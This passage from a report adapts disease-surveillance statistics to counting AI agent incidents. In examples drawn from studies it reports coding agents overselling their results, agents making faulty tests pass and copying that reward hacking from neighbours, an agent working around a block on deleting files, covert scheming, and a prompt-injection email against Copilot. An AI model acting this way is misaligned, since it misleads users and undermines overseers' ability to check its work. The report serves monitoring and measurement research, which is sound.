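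The menu link is a real case, used as a worked example in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of 8,600 coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce counts a session as "overselling success" if a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. A later apology doesn't remove the session from the count. In the menu link case, the agent's claim was reasonable because it had written the link itself and the software had deployed, but it had never seen the page. Transluce counted the case and marked it a "tough call", meaning that repeated judgements would fall on each side about half the time. Developers could report the number of tough calls next to the main count, which would show how much of a rise came from doubtful cases.

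A language model applied Transluce's rule, and a second model argued against each case the first called severe. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions in the public dataset included in the sample. If that share held for all sessions at developers A to E, they would record 1.8 million cases a week. It probably wouldn't hold, because coding sessions give agents many chances to report on their own work. Still, the gap between 1.8 million and 50 suggests how much a total can depend on a rule's wording.

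Researchers who catalogue public incidents have already settled many borderline questions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) has one record for each event or campaign, however many articles or victims it has, and merging duplicates reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. It also separates actual harm from harm shown to be possible. A coding agent's deletion of a company's live database counts as actual harm, while an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data counts as possible harm, because researchers demonstrated the attack and no customer is known to have suffered.

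Even with these rules, they marked 113 records as debatable because it was unclear whether the agent, an attacker or a person relying on the agent's output had acted. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved real harm. That figure could range from 27% to 42%, depending on how the debatable records are decided.

Agreement can be good when the people applying the rules have worked together. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 between two coauthors who independently judged whether and why to exclude each of 50 candidate incidents. Staff at rival companies, who have never discussed hard cases together and may prefer a lower count, would probably agree less often. Health departments rarely have to worry about that preference. A shared file of past borderline cases, with a ruling on each, would make it harder for that preference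 to influence decisions.

The same researchers also estimated how many incidents their search had missed. In a random sample of 280 records that the search had not selected, they found 23 that qualified, or 8.2%. There were 2,775 unselected records in total, so the search probably missed about 230 incidents while finding 695, a sensitivity of about 75%. Developers could check their own counts by regularly reading a random sample of sessions that their monitors did not flag. For events as rare as one in two million sessions, they would need to weight the sample towards risky sessions.

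### Broad and narrow categories

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) draw on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on AI agents should contain. They recommend fixed categories over narrative text, partly for privacy, though rare combinations of categories can still reveal whose incident it was. They note that each category must be broad enough to receive a reasonable number of reports but narrow enough to separate incidents that differ in important ways.

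The invented developers face a similar trade-off in noticing a rise. Suppose their 50 weekly incidents fall evenly into ten narrow categories. If the new trick from the earlier example raises every kind of incident by 40%, the total rises noticeably, from 50 to 70, but each category goes only from five to seven, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. If the trick doubles just one category, that category rises noticeably, from five to ten, but the total reaches only 55, well within its normal variation. The jump to ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least one of the ten categories will reach that count by chance in about 28% of weeks.

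Reporting narrow categories that add up to a few broad ones would let analysts look for patterns in both. This requires every incident to belong to exactly one narrow category, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether this is possible without making the categories too coarse to be informative. The Washington reviewer assigned each visit to one syndrome by ranking the syndromes and choosing the highest-ranked one that fit, so a visit that could count as either sepsis or rash was counted as sepsis. Classifying an incident in which an agent obeys a hidden instruction, works around a block and then reports success would require a similar ranking.

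Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme organised by technology and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Counts made under a revised scheme can't be compared with earlier ones, so developers would have to use both schemes for a while before switching.

### A four-part question and a misleading jump

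A definition has to specify whose incidents to count and over what period, as well as their category. To do this, Mengesha and colleagues start from a four-part question they call SORT: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For the running example, the question might be how many of the sessions in which an agent meets a restriction each week are ones where it works around that restriction. Changing the opportunity to all sessions would give a different rate from the same incidents.

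The analyst then estimates harm and exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, in two successive periods. The evidence is ranked in four tiers. The first is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. The second is estimates that combine several partial sources, and the third is ranges supplied by experts. The fourth applies when the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, in which case the analyst gives no figure. The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

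Comparing the periods places the problem on one of four trajectories. If the data cannot support a trend, the problem is unclassifiable.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring, since safeguards appear to work |
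| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still affected and find out why |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Perhaps nothing new |

The study's main case covers conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The study compared 2024 with 2025. As a first step, a language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching reports and estimated how many harms each one described.

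The harm count was two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Both 2024 harms were individual suicides. The 12 matching reports from 2025 included six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad answers, and three broad accounts of a wider problem. The broad accounts were a psychologists' warning about chatbots on Character.AI, OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a survey of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms, including suicide. The OpenAI statement and the persona survey account for almost the whole increase. The database count therefore changed from people who died to a mixture of people, test results, estimated users and software characters.

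A second database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), showed a similar jump, from eight matches for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and broad accounts, one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025. Fixing the unit in advance, as one person or one conversation, would have prevented both jumps.

To estimate the number of conversations directly, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine partial sources. They took OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, applied it to all major chatbots, and multiplied by estimates of US use. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that about 2.4 million of these had harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third even though the number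 rose. They classified the problem as mitigating. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave that label a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

The weakest part of this estimate is the share of bad responses, which comes from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce failures, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The real number of harmful responses may therefore be much lower than 4 million. The downward trend is more believable because OpenAI separately estimated a 65% fall in unsatisfactory responses in recent real traffic, but that estimate is also OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

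The framework suits yearly comparisons better than weekly alerts. It compares only two periods, so it would miss a rise that reversed within one of them. The four-part question would still be useful for surveillance, because developers would have to agree on the unit and the opportunity before they count anything.

### Why developers' published rates are not comparable

OpenAI's October 2025 figures were an early example of a developer publishing the kind of rate that a surveillance system would collect.

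| Sign in ChatGPT conversations | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, 0.15% would be more than a million people. The columns measure different things. Someone who sends 200 messages in a week, one of them alarming, counts fully towards the share of users but barely affects the share of messages. In the suicide row, the user figure requires explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. OpenAI says its estimates may change substantially as its methods develop, and later figures may not be comparable with these.

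Anthropic's categories differ from OpenAI's. The classifier that triggers a crisis-resources banner on Claude.ai flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as users who may be at risk, so a novelist could trigger it without meeting OpenAI's definition. Anthropic has also reported that 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations are "affective", mostly requests for interpersonal advice and coaching. This figure is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.15% for emotional attachment, although it is about 19 times as large, because it is a share of conversations rather than users, and asking for advice about a colleague does not indicate attachment to a chatbot.

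If developers agreed on one definition and one unit, these differences would disappear, but their classifiers would still make errors. Suppose two developers have the same true rate, with one conversation in a thousand showing signs of crisis.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of conversations | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Classifier's specificity | 99.95% | 99.99% |
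| Share the developer reports | 0.14% | 0.07% |

Developer A appears to have twice the problem. Its classifier finds more of the real cases, and it also raises more false alarms. If both companies know their classifiers' sensitivity and specificity, a standard correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

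The formula gives 0.10% for either column. To use it fairly, both companies have to run their classifiers on the same test set, a collection of conversations that people have already labelled, because labels vary from person to person. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) describes a classifier that marked 23.3% of a set of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency as educational. Correcting that figure gave 12.7% with one person's labels and 24.0% with another's, although the classifier and the posts were the same.

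A good test set for rare events would be expensive to build. Among 10,000 harmless conversations, A's classifier would raise about five false alarms and B's about one, which is too few to tell the classifiers apart reliably. Yet the false alarm rate matters most for rare categories, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows. The test set would therefore need perhaps 100,000 harmless conversations, along with many more real cases than a random sample would contain. It should also resemble each company's own traffic, since a classifier that does well on short questions may do badly on long role-play. Someone other than the developers should hold the test set and keep it secret, because the developers could otherwise tune their classifiers to pass.

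A very low reported rate is especially suspect. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on agents that handle transactions, concludes that a rate near zero from an insensitive check gives almost no information about the true rate. Without a shared test set, the developer with the worst monitoring could appear to have the safest product.

If the classifier stays the same, the test set matters less for detecting a rise in the pooled total, because a classifier that misses the same share of incidents every week still shows an increase. But if developer A's monitor improves from catching half of A's real incidents to catching three quarters, A's weekly count rises from 20 to 30 and the total from 50 to 60, even though the number of real incidents hasn't changed. Analysts could estimate the size of this jump before the switch by running the old and new versions on the same test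 set.

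## Counting by place and time, and dividing by use

With a case definition, a health department's analysts can decide which visits to count. They still have to assign each visit to a place, a day and an age group, and work out whether a higher count means more illness or just more patients. AI developers would face the same tasks, but "place" is much harder to define for software.

### Home address, hospital and age group

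The man with fever and cough in the January example might live in one county and visit a hospital in another. Hospital messages usually contain enough information to count him in either. Tarrant County in Texas, for instance, may receive a patient's age, home ZIP code (the US postcode) and county, the date and time of the visit, and the hospital's name and location. Counting by home address suits illnesses that people catch near home, such as those spread by contaminated tap water. Counting by hospital shows which emergency departments are busy.

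Neither method would find the source if he fell ill at an office in a third county, though home addresses can show who is far from home. New York City's health department receives data on 95% of the city's emergency visits, about 4 million a year. *Differentiating ZIP Codes in Syndromic Data; What Can They Tell Us?* describes using patients' ZIP codes to separate residents from commuters and out-of-town visitors.

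Missing or invalid ZIP codes can distort local counts. According to CDC, ESSENCE groups ZIP codes into county regions and puts patients with a blank or invalid code into a region called "other". If a hospital stopped sending valid codes, illness would appear to drop in the counties it serves, while the national total stayed the same.

Counting by age group helps because a rise in one group can be hard to see in the total. Ten extra visits by children under two would barely change a total of 300, but they might double the count for that age group. The Washington State Department of Health's *Working with RHINO* (2023), a handbook for users of the state's data, suggests tracking falls among people aged 65 and over separately.

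### A share of visits instead of a count

Between 2017 and 2022, the number of facilities sending data to the American programme rose by 72.6%, to 5,678, according to CDC's *How Data Quality Filters Work*. Recorded visits rose by 56.4%. Raw counts of influenza-like illness would therefore rise across those years partly because new hospitals had joined.

Analysts can deal with this by keeping only the hospitals that report steadily. CDC measures steadiness with the coefficient of variation:

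coefficient of variation = (standard deviation of weekly visits ÷ average weekly visits) × 100

A hospital that averages 1,000 visits a week with a standard deviation of 100 has a coefficient of variation of 10%. A hospital that sends no data for half the year and then reports 1,000 visits a week has one of about 100%. CDC recommends a limit of 45% for long-term comparisons, which would exclude the second hospital. *The Impact of Heatwaves on Community Morbidity and Healthcare Usage* was stricter, comparing only the 18 emergency departments in England that had reported continuously from 2012 to 2014. These filters make the trend more reliable but discard data.

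The other solution is to divide by all visits. Suppose 30 of 1,000 visits are for influenza-like illness, and a new hospital adds 500 visits, 15 of them for the same syndrome. The count rises from 30 to 45, but the share stays at 3%. *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* (Kim, Pasco and colleagues, 2026) used the share for this reason to compare 173 local areas. A rate per resident would have required knowing how many people each hospital serves, which is hard to find out.

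They also found that a state's figures can miss large local differences. Some local influenza peaks came more than five weeks before or after the state's peak, and some were up to 2.8 times as high. But they left out areas with fewer than 250,000 people because the weekly figures there were too noisy.

A share can mislead when the total changes for unrelated reasons. *The COVID-19 pandemic* (Elliot, Harcourt and colleagues, 2020) describes how people in England began avoiding hospitals in March 2020. Acute respiratory infections rose dramatically as a share of emergency visits, although the number of visits for them was flat or slightly down. The share for heart conditions looked stable, although the number of visits had fallen by almost half, which was alarming because people with heart attacks were probably staying at home. The surveillance team switched from percentages to counts. Publishing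 both from the start would have made the problem easier to see, and publishing AI incident counts alongside the usage figures they are divided by would help in the same way.

### Late reports and weekday patterns

Analysts assign a visit to the day it happened, even if the record arrives later. Alabama expects hospitals to send 95% of their records within 24 hours of a visit, according to CDC's *Alabama Department of Public Health–Syndromic Surveillance*. Delays have sometimes varied widely by source. The *Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008* gives a median delay of four hours for civilian emergency departments, but about two days for military and veterans' facilities. An analyst who combined these sources on a Wednesday would have had most of Tuesday's civilian visits but few from military and veterans' facilities.

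Because the newest days are always incomplete, illness can seem to be falling when it isn't. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting, which in its simplest form is a division:

estimated final count = count so far ÷ share of reports that have usually arrived by now

Suppose developers A to E usually record 60% of a week's incidents by the end of that week, 90% a week later, and all of them a week after that.

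| When the incidents happened | Recorded so far | Share usually recorded by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks ago | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Last week | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| This week | 42 | 60% | 70 |

The recorded counts fall from 50 to 42, but incidents have probably risen by 40%, to about 70. This estimate is less certain than a complete count of 70 would be, because a count of 42 commonly varies by six or seven by chance, and dividing by 0.6 increases that variation to about eleven.

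The correction also assumes that developers keep reporting at the same speed. If a new legal deadline led them to record 80% of incidents in the first week, an ordinary week of 50 incidents would produce 40 early records. The old correction would turn those into 67, so faster reporting would cause a false alarm. Correcting for delay cannot add incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a slightly less conspicuous incident might never have been recorded.

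Weekly patterns are easier to handle. Emergency departments are usually busiest on Mondays, so analysts compare Mondays with earlier Mondays or add up whole weeks. AI use at work presumably drops at weekends, and weekly totals would remove that pattern too, though not the effect of holidays. Developers would need to agree on a common clock, since Sunday evening in California is already Monday in Tokyo. They would also need a rule for dating incidents in agent sessions that last several days, such as using the day the incident happened rather than the day the session began.

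### What "place" could mean for AI

Health departments count by place because people who live near each other often share water, air and infections, and because investigators can go there. A useful "place" for AI would be a group of sessions that might share a cause and that someone could act on.

| Possible "place" | What a cluster there could point to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Country of use | A misuse technique spreading in one language | Users can hide their location |
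| Model version | A fault that arose in training | Each version belongs to one developer and may last only months |
| Product | A flaw in the tools around the model, such as its web browser | Companies divide their products differently |
| Industry | Attackers who target one sector | Developers often don't know what a customer does |
| Connected agents | Behaviour that spreads from one agent to another | Someone has to record which agents can read each other's work |

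Counting by country is the closest match to counting by county, but it is probably the least useful, because a fault in a model would show up in many countries at once. Counting by model version is better for finding a faulty release. If developer E's incidents double after it launches a new model, a count by version would show whether the increase came from that model.

But counts by version can't be pooled across rivals, because no two developers share a version. Developers could instead split their counts by time since release, as hospitals split visits by patient age. Every developer releases new models, and a combined count for models less than a month old would show whether models tend to cause trouble in their first weeks.

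Using several of these groupings at once would leave very few incidents in each cell of the table. Fifty incidents a week, split across ten countries and five product types, would average one per cell.

Links between agents have no obvious equivalent in a table of hospital visits, which records where patients live but not whom they met. These links matter because agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads along them. The agents had to complete a programming task, but one of the tests that checked their code expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told them to report the problem if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

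For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, and one planted agent cheated every time. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached only 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings.

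Neighbours might behave alike for reasons other than copying, such as working on the same tempting problem. Vaid's smaller experiments make copying the more likely explanation, because they changed only what an agent could see. For one model, GPT-4.1, showing the agent a single cheat that the system had accepted raised cheating from 9% to 86%.

It is uncertain how common this is outside the laboratory. The network experiment used only one model, and when its agents moved to a second problem, none cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested in smaller groups, never cheated. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* provides some evidence from real incidents. It describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a group of agents via a message board, though how strongly is unclear.

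If incidents cluster this way, a developer should report the number of connected groups involved as well as the number of incidents. Thirty incidents among agents that share one code repository may have a single source and fix, while thirty incidents at thirty unrelated customers are more likely to come from the model itself or from a technique that many users have learned.

### Dividing incidents by use

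Developers A to E together run 100 million sessions a week and record 50 incidents. That count is the product of three quantities:

expected count = exposure × true rate × detection rate

The expected number of recorded incidents is exposure times the true rate times the detection rate. Exposure is the number of sessions in millions, the true rate is the number of incidents that happen per million sessions, and the detection rate is the share of those incidents that developers notice and record. If there are 100 million sessions, one incident happens per million, and developers record half of them, the expected count is 100 × 1 × 0.5 = 50.

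Suppose that over several months use grows to 160 million sessions a week and recorded incidents rise to 72. A headline could accurately report a 44% increase, but recorded incidents per million sessions have fallen from 0.50 to 0.45. This suggests that agents have become slightly safer, though other explanations fit the same numbers.

| Explanation | Sessions (millions) | True incidents per million | Detection rate | Recorded incidents |
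|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1.0 | 50% | 50 |
| Agents became safer | 160 | 0.9 | 50% | 72 |
| Monitoring became worse | 160 | 1.0 | 45% | 72 |
| Agents became more dangerous and monitoring much worse | 160 | 1.5 | 30% | 72 |

Chance could also explain the 72 if it is the figure for a single week. At the old rate, 160 million sessions would produce 80 recorded incidents on average, and a count with that average commonly varies by about nine through chance alone.

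The mix of uses could also have changed. Suppose half of the original 100 million sessions were coding, with 0.9 recorded incidents per million, and half were shopping, with 0.1. That gives 45 coding incidents and 5 shopping incidents, or 50 in all. If coding then grows to 70 million sessions and shopping to 90 million, the same rates give 63 and 9, which add up to exactly 72. The overall rate falls although neither product has become safer. This is a good reason to collect exposure separately for each product.

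The choice of denominator can reverse the trend. In the next table, people give agents more tasks and longer ones. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes at each step.

| Denominator | Before | After | Incidents per unit before | Incidents per unit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 million | 160 million | 0.50 per million | 0.45 per million | −10% |
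| Users | 20 million | 24 million | 2.5 per million | 3.0 per million | +20% |
| Agent-hours | 25 million | 80 million | 2.0 per million | 0.9 per million | −55% |
| Tokens | 5 trillion | 24 trillion | 10 per trillion | 3 per trillion | −70% |

All four rates are correct. An average user is more likely to experience an incident than before, because each user now runs more sessions, while an average hour of an agent's work is less likely to include one. Users are therefore the right denominator for estimating how many people an incident might affect. Agent-hours suit long tasks that run without supervision. They are also more reliable than sessions when an agent splits its work among 50 helpers, because one developer might log that work as one session and another as 51.

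Tokens are convenient because developers already count them for billing. But different models divide text differently, and a model that writes out long reasoning uses many more tokens for the same task. Sessions are easy to understand if every developer ends a session by the same rule. For workarounds, the best denominator would be the number of sessions in which an agent met a restriction, as in the four-part question from the framework of Mengesha and colleagues. Few developers may be able to count those yet, so sessions and agent-hours, both broken down by product, would be a reasonable start.

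No choice of denominator solves the problem of detection. A developer can estimate its detection rate by staging known incidents and seeing how many its monitor flags, although staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones. It can also compare two sources. Imagine that developer A's monitor finds 20 incidents in a week, users report 12, and six are on both lists. The monitor caught six of the 12 that users reported, or half. If it catches half of all incidents, the real total is about 40:

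estimated total = (20 × 12) ÷ 6 = 40

Epidemiologists call this capture–recapture, after a method for counting wild animals. It assumes the two sources detect incidents independently. Monitors and users probably both detect the most blatant incidents, so the real total is probably higher than 40 and the detection rate lower than 50%.

### Driverless cars with and without mileage

Analysts can use California's collision and mileage records for driverless cars to test how much they could learn without such data, which is rarely possible. Abraham and colleagues started with 75 press-reported driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025. They wanted to assign each month to one of six phases, similar to the four trajectories of Mengesha and colleagues. In order, the phases are no known incidents, rare incidents, rapid expansion, a persistently high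 level without effective safeguards, a persistent level that safeguards contain, and rare incidents under control.

The study applied the same rules to the press-based counts and to the state's mandatory collision reports. The two series had a weak correlation of 0.123, and shifting one by up to six months to allow for slow reporting never raised it above 0.199. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.062. Empty months again account for many of the disagreements, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state had at least one collision in every month. The exact percentages may be off, since the study counts 85 months in a period whose dates span 74, but even much higher agreement would still have been poor.

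The case of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, shows how badly press-based counts can mislead. Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the press-based series, incidents rose slightly even though exposure had collapsed, because the accident drew so much coverage that the detection rate rose.

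From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that the incident count reflects growing deployment rather than growing danger.

The data are too weak to establish a decline. If the rate were not changing, a trend at least as strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The numerator and denominator also don't match well, because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. Dividing press-reported incidents by miles gives a rate that still depends on the share of incidents the press detects. Dividing California's own collision count by mileage would avoid that problem. The mileage does show rapid growth,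 so a flat incident count is poor evidence that the risk stayed flat.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people, have no equivalent of mileage. The study analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and estimated exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked eight open-source deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. It halved the weight of each bookmark every two years and adjusted for public attention using Google searches for "deepfake". After these adjustments, the risk appeared to shift upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and on average it stayed higher for the remaining 43 months.

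That shift persisted under many changes to the model's settings. Its meaning is less certain, because bookmarks, the substitute for use, show interest in a tool rather than use of it. Incidents peaked at 13.2 a month in the last eight months of the data, yet the adjusted risk was back near its long-term average because bookmarks had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really fallen or bookmarks had just grown faster than incidents.

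They conclude that statistics from incident databases are not enough, and that experts should decide which phase a problem is in. To show this for driverless cars, they read the individual reports, left out Tesla incidents because a human was supervising, and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This recovered changes in deployment that the statistics had not shown. The test is modest, though, because the researchers acted as their own experts and already had the state's records. It would be more convincing with a panel that had not seen those records.

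Abraham and colleagues have a stronger case for expert judgement when the question is what to do next. After a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its driverless testing, and regulators knew which company to contact. Nobody could withdraw deepfake tools that anonymous users had already copied thousands of times. A count cannot show that difference, and the paper describes its framework as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

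### Incidents that users posted on X

Users of AI systems often post screenshots when something goes wrong, which gives researchers a source of incidents that doesn't depend on developers or journalists. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, used these posts to look for scheming. They defined scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, and they also counted related behaviour that was covert or against instructions, but not both.

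They collected about 3.39 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A second model scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5, the minimum for an incident. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. In one, an agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them, which would fit the draft category for working around a restriction.

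Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening, which the researchers used as a measure of discussion about scheming, rose only 1.7-fold. The increase in incidents is far too large to be chance, and the growth in discussion does not easily explain it.

The study has no figures for use, so it cannot show whether agents became more likely to misbehave. Suppose people became 1.7 times as likely to post evidence of an incident, matching the rise in discussion. The remaining increase is 4.9 ÷ 1.7, or about 2.9-fold. If use of agents also grew 2.9-fold in those five months, the rate of incidents per use did not change. Growth that large is plausible, since several more capable agents and the popular open-source agent software OpenClaw came out during the period. If use only doubled, the rate rose by about 45%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues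 acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The total of 698 is also uncertain. Of those incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5, so raising the minimum by one point would leave 182. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other, but people can fake screenshots or mistake an ordinary error for deception. Many other incidents are never posted on X because the users work under confidentiality rules or don't realise anything unusual has happened.

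Even so, the posts show that this behaviour happens in ordinary use, and the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the cases. The posts could also help to check developers' reports. If developers' counts per session stayed flat while public evidence of the same behaviour grew much faster than use, a custodian would have good reason to ask whether the developers' monitors were missing more cases than before.

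## Setting the alarm threshold

If developers A to E usually record a combined 50 incidents a week and then record 60, the extra ten could be the start of a real problem or just chance. Lowering the alert threshold catches small rises earlier but causes more false alarms. Setting a threshold also requires estimating the normal count and how much it varies, and detection methods differ mainly in how they make these estimates.

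### Alerts from seven days of history

Before 2001, most detection methods needed at least five years of past data. After the anthrax letters that autumn, health departments wanted something they could use at once. CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) can start with as little as one week of data, as Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, explain. Its simplest rule is C1:

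C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous seven days) ÷ standard deviation of those seven days

The standard deviation measures how far counts typically are from their mean. EARS raises an alert when C1 is above 3, meaning today's count is more than three standard deviations above the recent mean.

The same rule works with weekly counts. Suppose the five developers together reported 48, 52, 50, 47, 55, 51 and 47 incidents in the past seven weeks. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 2.94, so the threshold is 50 + 3 × 2.94, or 58.8. A count of 60 in the eighth week raises an alert.

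This is probably a false alarm. When incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, their weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. For an average of 50 that is 7.07, so 60 is 1.4 standard deviations above it. A count of 60 or more would occur in about 9% of weeks even if nothing had changed. The counts in the seven baseline weeks happened to be close together, which made the threshold far too low.

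Seven weeks of data are too few to measure variation well. If analysts knew the true mean and standard deviation of a steady series with normal (bell-shaped) variation, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would give a false alarm in 0.135% of weeks, or about once in 14 years. When they estimate both from the previous seven weeks, the rate rises to about 1.5%, or once every 15 months.

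Real data can make this worse. The blog post *Is the answer to everything Gaussian?* points out that this kind of threshold assumes a baseline with no trend, weekday pattern or earlier outbreak. The threshold also assumes independent counts, so if neighbouring days tend to be high or low together, the estimated standard deviation may be too small.

C2 uses the same formula but leaves a gap of two days between the baseline and today. Without the gap, an outbreak that builds over several days raises the very mean that analysts compare it with. C3 adds up the excesses from three days:

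C3 = sum, over today and the two previous days, of max(0, C2 − 1)

C3 raises an alert above 2. If C2 is 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9 on three successive days, no day comes near C2's threshold of 3, but C3 is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.4, which is enough for an alert.

### Lasting rises, trends and seasons

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, extends the idea behind C3 to any number of weeks. Each week, the analyst converts the count into z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the expected count, and updates a running total S:

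new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

The constant k is the excess the analyst will tolerate, and an alert follows when S passes a limit, h. Suppose incidents at the five developers rise by 20% and stay there, so the weekly total averages 60. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, each week of exactly 60 incidents adds 1.41 − 0.5 = 0.91 to S, which passes 4 in the fifth week. The weekly total would exceed a simple threshold of three Poisson standard deviations, at 71.2, in only about 7% of weeks, so the average wait for an alert would be about 14 weeks.

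CUSUM can raise many false alarms if analysts set it to be very sensitive. *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2018) tested several versions on 42 kinds of simulated series for South Korea's disease agency. The best version had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 81%, but only 36% of its alerts were correct. Two forecasting methods had specificities above 98% but sensitivities below one third.

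Illness also has seasons and long-term trends, which a regression can include. The Farrington method, which *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) describes as more popular at European health agencies, usually fits about five years of weekly data:

log(expected count) = constant + trend × week number + seasonal term

The seasonal term lets analysts compare this January with earlier Januaries. They then calculate an exceedance score:

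exceedance score = (observed count − expected count) ÷ (threshold − expected count)

A score of 1 or more raises an alert. If the expected count is 50 incidents and the threshold is 70, a count of 60 scores 0.5 and a count of 72 scores 1.1. The current version, Farrington Flexible, gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so old outbreaks do not inflate the expected count.

Farrington Flexible allows for more variation than a Poisson distribution does. This would matter for AI because incidents often arrive in bunches, as when one Anthropic model submitted 19 visa applications in a month. With a mean of 50 incidents a week, if bunching doubles the variance of the weekly total, the standard deviation rises from 7.07 to 10, and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean rises from 71 to 80. Analysts who assumed that incidents were independent would then set the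 threshold too low and get too many false alarms.

England's syndromic service uses a regression called RAMMIE, short for "rising activity, multilevel mixed effects, indicator emphasis". It models daily counts, adjusting for the month, the day of the week and public holidays. It raises an alert if the observed count is both above three and more than three standard deviations above the expected count. The model includes a measure of data volume, which *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* gives as either the number of registered patients or the day's total activity. For AI, the equivalent would be the number of sessions, so that growth in use alone would not raise an alert.

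RAMMIE can apply two thresholds to the same count. *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data during air pollution* describes one based on the previous two years and another based on the previous two weeks. During a bad but ordinary influenza season, the count might exceed the two-week threshold while cases are rising but never exceed the two-year one.

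### How the methods did in simulations

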